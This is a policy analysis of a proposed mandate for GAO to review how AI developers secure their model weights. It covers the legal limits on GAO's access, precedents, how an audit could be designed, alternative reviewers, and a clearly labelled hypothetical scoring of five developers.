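GAO's 2026 tests of AI platforms did not examine how well the companies guard their model weights. Months before GAO published the results, two House members had drafted a law that would have GAO examine this. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had also requested GAO's review of AI laws, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the text on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, which members publish for comment before they introduce a bill.

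### What section 321 would ask for

Section 321 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would give GAO one year from enactment to report on how developers protect the weights of "highly capable AI models". GAO would have to describe the physical, digital and other safeguards and judge whether they are sufficient to reduce the risks the models pose and to prevent theft or loss in a security breach. It would also have to recommend action to Congress. The same report would cover the security of open source software, including whether its maintainers have the resources they need.

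Section 321 is little more than a page long and does not give GAO the right to enter a company, read its files or question its staff. It has no rules on security clearances or trade secrets, does not require a public version, and does not define "highly capable". The draft defines a "frontier model" elsewhere as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but section 321 does not use the term.

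Mandates for GAO are often this short because its standing powers cover federal agencies. The lack of an access clause for GAO matters here because the developers are private companies. Section 112 of the same draft, by contrast, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors and give them timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. A developer that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

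### What happened to the proposal

Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's safety rules into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, but left out the review of model weights. The bill would instead have GAO report every year on how many licensed auditors there are, whether they can meet demand, and whether they are independent of the AI industry. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day.

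Most of the rest of the draft went into 11 other bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that all 11 had cleared the House science committee but none had reached the House floor. It is unclear whether any of them contains section 321. Obernolte hoped the energy and commerce committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and the House could vote on a combined bill in December.

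By 1 December the sponsors no longer agreed on a text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte. Her version would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The roundup's summary of her changes does not mention a GAO review of model weights.

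The annual defence bill was another possible route, since Congress passes one every year and members attach unrelated measures to it. Lau and colleagues described a push to add limits on chip exports to the bill for fiscal year 2027, but did not mention a review of weights. They may have left one out, because defence and intelligence bills are long and a study provision takes up only a few lines. If Congress does not pass the proposal before its session ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

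### What GAO can already demand

GAO's powers to examine public spending and government programmes come from sections 712 and 717 of Title 31 of the US Code. Neither section clearly covers a company that trains a model in its own data centre with its investors' money. GAO could examine the government's side, such as what a federal agency knows about the company's security.

Under section 716, GAO can sue for an agency's record if the agency still withholds it 20 days after a written request. The law makes exceptions, including one for foreign intelligence files. An agency might therefore refuse to show GAO its intelligence on foreign plans to steal model weights.

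GAO has much less power over people outside the government. It can subpoena a record from them only if a law or an agreement already requires them to make it available.

A federal contract can be such an agreement, and many AI developers sell to the government. Most contracts above a modest value that agencies award without sealed bids must let GAO examine records that directly pertain to the contract and interview employees about it. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court read "directly pertain" narrowly. GAO wanted a drug company's cost records, and the Court denied it access to records of research, marketing and other general expenses that the company had not charged to its government contracts. By the same reasoning, GAO could probably check whether a developer kept a security promise in a contract, but not how it protects its weights in general.

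If Congress passed section 321 as drafted, GAO could ask the developers for information, but they could refuse. The companies with the worst security would have the most reason to do so. GAO's auditing standards would require it to disclose the refusals, and a company might cooperate to avoid being named, but this would give GAO only weak leverage.

Congress could solve most of this with one sentence in a statute requiring developers to make records on the security of their weights available to the Comptroller General. GAO's existing subpoena power would then cover those records. A committee report would not be enough, because it can direct GAO's work but cannot bind companies.

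### When Congress opened other doors

Congress has given GAO this kind of access before. From 1933 until 1978, GAO could not audit the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A 1978 law allowed audits but excluded monetary policy and required the regulator's written consent before GAO could examine an open bank on site. GAO could read a sample of the regulators' own bank examinations, but its staff could not publicly identify any open bank, because Congress had decided that a published weakness could start a run on a healthy bank. An AI developer could similarly argue that publishing its security weaknesses would help thieves.

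During the 2008 financial crisis, Congress set up a $700 billion rescue programme and told GAO to report on it at least every 60 days. At first GAO had a right of access to the programme but not to the companies that took its money. Congress extended that right to the companies in May 2009. This was easier to justify than access to an AI developer would be, because the companies had accepted public funds.

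The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then ordered a one-off audit of the Federal Reserve's emergency lending and let GAO audit later lending programmes. GAO must withhold the names of borrowers in a later programme, even from Congress, and release an unredacted report one year after the Federal Reserve ends the programme. Under GAO's usual practice, members of Congress can normally read the restricted report, but the public has no guarantee of ever seeing what was withheld.

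GAO has also examined private companies that cooperated voluntarily. In 2017 hackers broke into Equifax, a company that compiles credit records, and stole personal data on at least 145 million people. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018, GAO-18-559) used documents from Equifax and its security consultant, interviews, and a visit to the company's data centre. GAO explained in detail how the attackers entered through a known software flaw that Equifax had not fixed and went undetected for about 76 days, partly because an expired digital certificate had stopped a monitoring device from inspecting encrypted traffic.

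The Equifax review shows that GAO can explain a company's security to the public without helping attackers much, at least after the company has fixed the vulnerability. It is weaker evidence that companies would give GAO access voluntarily. Equifax's breach was already a public disaster and several committees were investigating it, so refusing GAO would have looked very bad. Federal agencies were also Equifax customers, and three of them had checked its security themselves. GAO relied on Equifax's account of the repairs and made no recommendations.

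A developer has less reason to cooperate if nobody is known to have stolen its weights. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, GAO-25-107651), GAO asked commercial developers how they build, test and release generative AI. They discussed their general practices but withheld details that GAO had no right to demand, such as exactly what data they had trained their models on. Security arrangements are at least as sensitive as training data, so a voluntary review of how developers protect their weights would probably produce a similarly general report.

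### What a workable mandate must settle

GAO would need access to records, interviews with staff, visits to the places where developers store and use model weights, and a chance to watch the security controls work. The FRONTIER Act's clause for private auditors, which covers "materials, records, personnel, systems", is a good model. Records are the easiest part legally, because a company can challenge a subpoena in court before it complies. Site visits are harder, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer refuses them entry. The mandate should therefore let GAO seek a court order.

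The mandate must also define which companies it covers. The top tier in the House FRONTIER bill consists of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A definition this narrow keeps GAO's review manageable but makes each company easier to identify in a public report.

A description of how a developer protects its weights could also reveal trade secrets about how its computing clusters work. Section 716 requires GAO to keep an agency's records as confidential as the agency itself must, but that duty does not cover records from a company, so Congress would have to write an equivalent one, with penalties for leaks.

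Developers would also want to control how auditors handle evidence. For one kind of audit, the FRONTIER Act lets them ban copying, restrict note-taking and make auditors read documents on site. If these limits were applied strictly to GAO, they would conflict with the Yellow Book, which requires auditors to keep enough evidence for another experienced auditor to follow their work. As a compromise, the company could keep the evidence in a sealed archive that GAO has the right to revisit. GAO should never hold a copy of the model weights, because that would make its own network a target.

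To judge whether a developer's safeguards are "sufficient", GAO must know whom they are meant to stop. A control that stops a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) proposed five security levels, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states, and listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. If Congress named a level in its mandate, GAO would have a standard to measure against. Otherwise, developers could ask who had chosen the criteria, as the health department did in 2008 about GAO's 15 laboratory controls.

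The evidence on foreign intelligence services is classified. GAO has staff with clearances, but many of the engineers who would have to fix the problems may not have them. Each developer should therefore receive its own findings in a form that its security staff can read. Anthropic did not have enough detail to reproduce GAO's 2026 chatbot results, and a developer given as little detail after a security audit could not fix the problems.

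GAO may need to test a developer's controls as well as check that they exist, because it found in 2018 that weapons with the right controls installed could still be easy to hack. A covert test like those at airports would be risky. GAO is probably not among the law enforcement and intelligence agencies exempt from the federal computer crime law, so its investigators would need the developer's consent or explicit authority from Congress. A test could also damage a system that customers rely on, or create an opening that a real thief could use.

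A safer method would be for GAO to first read the results of attacks that developers have already commissioned on their own systems, as it read the Pentagon's test reports in 2018. Specialists chosen by GAO would then run a few more attacks under agreed rules. They could try to remove a dummy file as large as the model weights, so that a successful attack would not create a stolen copy of the weights. Senior managers would know about the test, but the staff who monitor the network should not, because airport screeners did better when they could recognise the testers.

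The mandate should require a public version of GAO's report and set a deadline for it. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to notify Congress about emergency orders in documents that are unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary. The same wording would not be enough here, because a report can be unclassified and still never reach the public, as GAO's 2026 review of F-35 production showed.

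The law would also have to name the agency that does the sensitivity review, because a private company has no power to classify anything. Developers could propose deletions to protect their trade secrets, and GAO would decide on them. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials can challenge a developer's deletion as too broad, and the Commerce Department must rule within 30 days. Developers must also describe and justify what they remove. A similar rule for GAO's report could bar anyone from withholding all of it.

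### Whether GAO is the right reviewer

Even with full access, GAO would struggle to meet a one-year deadline. GAO took 18 months to issue a restricted report on 24 systems at one agency, the CDC, which had no right to refuse. A review of AI developers would involve several companies, unfamiliar technology and possible lawsuits, and GAO has lost many of its IT staff. Two years would be more realistic, or one year for a review limited to a few controls.

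The two main alternatives to GAO review are licensed private auditors, which the bills call independent verification organisations, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that CAISI already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that the June draft would give it a permanent legal basis and $300 million over three years.

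| | GAO under section 321 | Licensed auditors under the FRONTIER Act | CAISI under the June draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to developers | Voluntary | Records, staff and systems, with fines for refusal | Voluntary |
| Who pays | Congress | The developer | Congress |
| Frequency | One report | A report at least every six months | No fixed schedule |
| Subject | Protection of weights, and open source software | All measures against catastrophic risk, including protection of weights | Model testing, guidelines and voluntary standards |
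| What can follow | Recommendations to Congress | Recommended fixes, and referral to the Commerce Department if the danger is imminent | Advice, and licensing of private auditors |

The private auditors have the best access and would return regularly, but the developer hires and pays them. To reduce this conflict of interest, the FRONTIER Act would require auditors to demonstrate their independence to get a licence, which they could lose if a model they had approved turned out to be unsafe. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this system, argues that competing auditors would improve their methods faster than Congress could update a law. Competition may do that, but it could also lead auditors to be easy on their clients. The bill's sponsors evidently saw this danger, since they would have GAO report on the auditors' independence every year.

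The private auditors' reports would also take time. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable auditor was licensed, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one, and the first report could come six months after that. Even if the department issued the first licence as soon as the rules were ready, Congress might wait two years for a report, which would cover other subjects besides the weights.

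CAISI probably knows more about AI models than GAO does. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft would require CAISI to publish guidance on threats such as data leaks and model theft, but also to help industry adopt AI. CAISI depends on developers' goodwill for access. It also answers to the commerce secretary, so a president who did not want bad news about American AI companies could influence what it published. GAO answers to Congress, though the fight over its next head has put its reputation at risk.

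If the FRONTIER Act became law, GAO could review private audits of AI developers' security without any new power. The auditors would send their full reports to the Commerce Department, making them agency records, which section 716 lets GAO read. The Act exempts the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, but that exemption does not apply to GAO. GAO could then compare the auditors' findings on different developers, check whether the department acted on them, and publish a summary. As with the weapons tests, its review would be limited to what the auditors had looked for.

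GAO could sensibly do one review with full access, to give Congress a starting point, and leave regular checks to licensed auditors. It would then audit the department that supervises those auditors. GAO is less suited to permanent supervision because it cannot give orders. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that the Comptroller General cannot exercise executive power because Congress can remove him. A law that let GAO license or fine AI developers would probably be unconstitutional for the same reason.

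### A hypothetical review of five developers

Suppose Congress adds an access clause to section 321, and GAO examines five developers, which it labels A to E. The companies and numbers in this example are invented. GAO checks each developer for 20 controls, in four groups of five.

| Controls in place (out of 5 per group) | A | B | C | D | E | All (out of 25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
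| Limits on who can reach the weights | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Protection of buildings and machines | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 21 |
| Detecting and blocking a copy on its way out | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Checks on staff and suppliers | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| Total (out of 20) | 18 | 17 | 11 | 16 | 7 | 69 out of 100 |

The restricted report would name the companies and give the result of each of the 100 checks. It would explain, for example, that testers at Developer E used a contractor's account to reach a storage system and spent a weekend copying a dummy file to an outside server. It would identify the account, the system and the missing alarm, and recommend a fix for each. GAO should give each developer only its own part, because a single document describing the weaknesses of all five would be valuable to attackers.

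The public version could report that the five developers had 69 of the 100 controls in place, that they were best at protecting buildings and worst at detecting a copy being taken out, and that testers at one company had removed a dummy file undetected. It could recommend that Congress require developers to monitor large data transfers. It would also include GAO's usual disclosure of what it had left out.

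GAO might also want to publish the table with its letters, so that readers could see how much the companies differ. The letters would do little to hide the companies' identities, as with the five laboratories in 2008. A reader with no other information has a one-in-five chance of guessing which company is E. If the report also mentions that D and E rent all their computing from other firms, and journalists know which two developers do that, the chance rises to one in two.

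The companies could disclose their scores themselves. The average score is 13.8, so Developer A has good reason to announce its 18. The average of the other four is then 12.75, and B gains by announcing its 17. Once D has announced its 16, the two silent companies average 9. C's score of 11 is poor, but C is better off publishing it than letting customers assume 9, which leaves E as the only company that hasn't announced its score.

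Leaving out the columns for A to E would not prevent this. If GAO published only the total of 69 and four companies announced scores that add up to 62, anyone could work out that the fifth had 7. Vague wording would help only a little. If GAO wrote that "about half" of the 25 checks on outgoing copies had succeeded, meaning between 10 and 15, the other four developers would account for 13, so E could have at most two of the five controls. Congress could forbid developers to disclose their results, but they would object that the government was stopping them from telling the truth about their own products, and a court might agree.

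Delaying publication would protect E better than replacing company names with letters. GAO could give the restricted findings to the developers and Congress immediately, wait six months, check the repairs as it did at the CDC, and only then publish. If E had added 11 of its 13 missing controls by then, the public version could report that it had gone from 7 controls to 18. The mandate could also borrow from Dodd-Frank and require GAO to name the companies after a year. Each developer would then know that the public would eventually see its score, and that it still had time to improve it.

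The decision is harder if a developer has fixed none of its security weaknesses by the end of the year. Naming it would help thieves choose a target, but a foreign intelligence service that wants model weights can probe all five companies, so the name would save it little effort. The name would be more useful to the developer's customers and to the members of Congress who have to decide whether to regulate the developer. GAO could publish the name and the score, and keep the list of missing controls in the restricted report.
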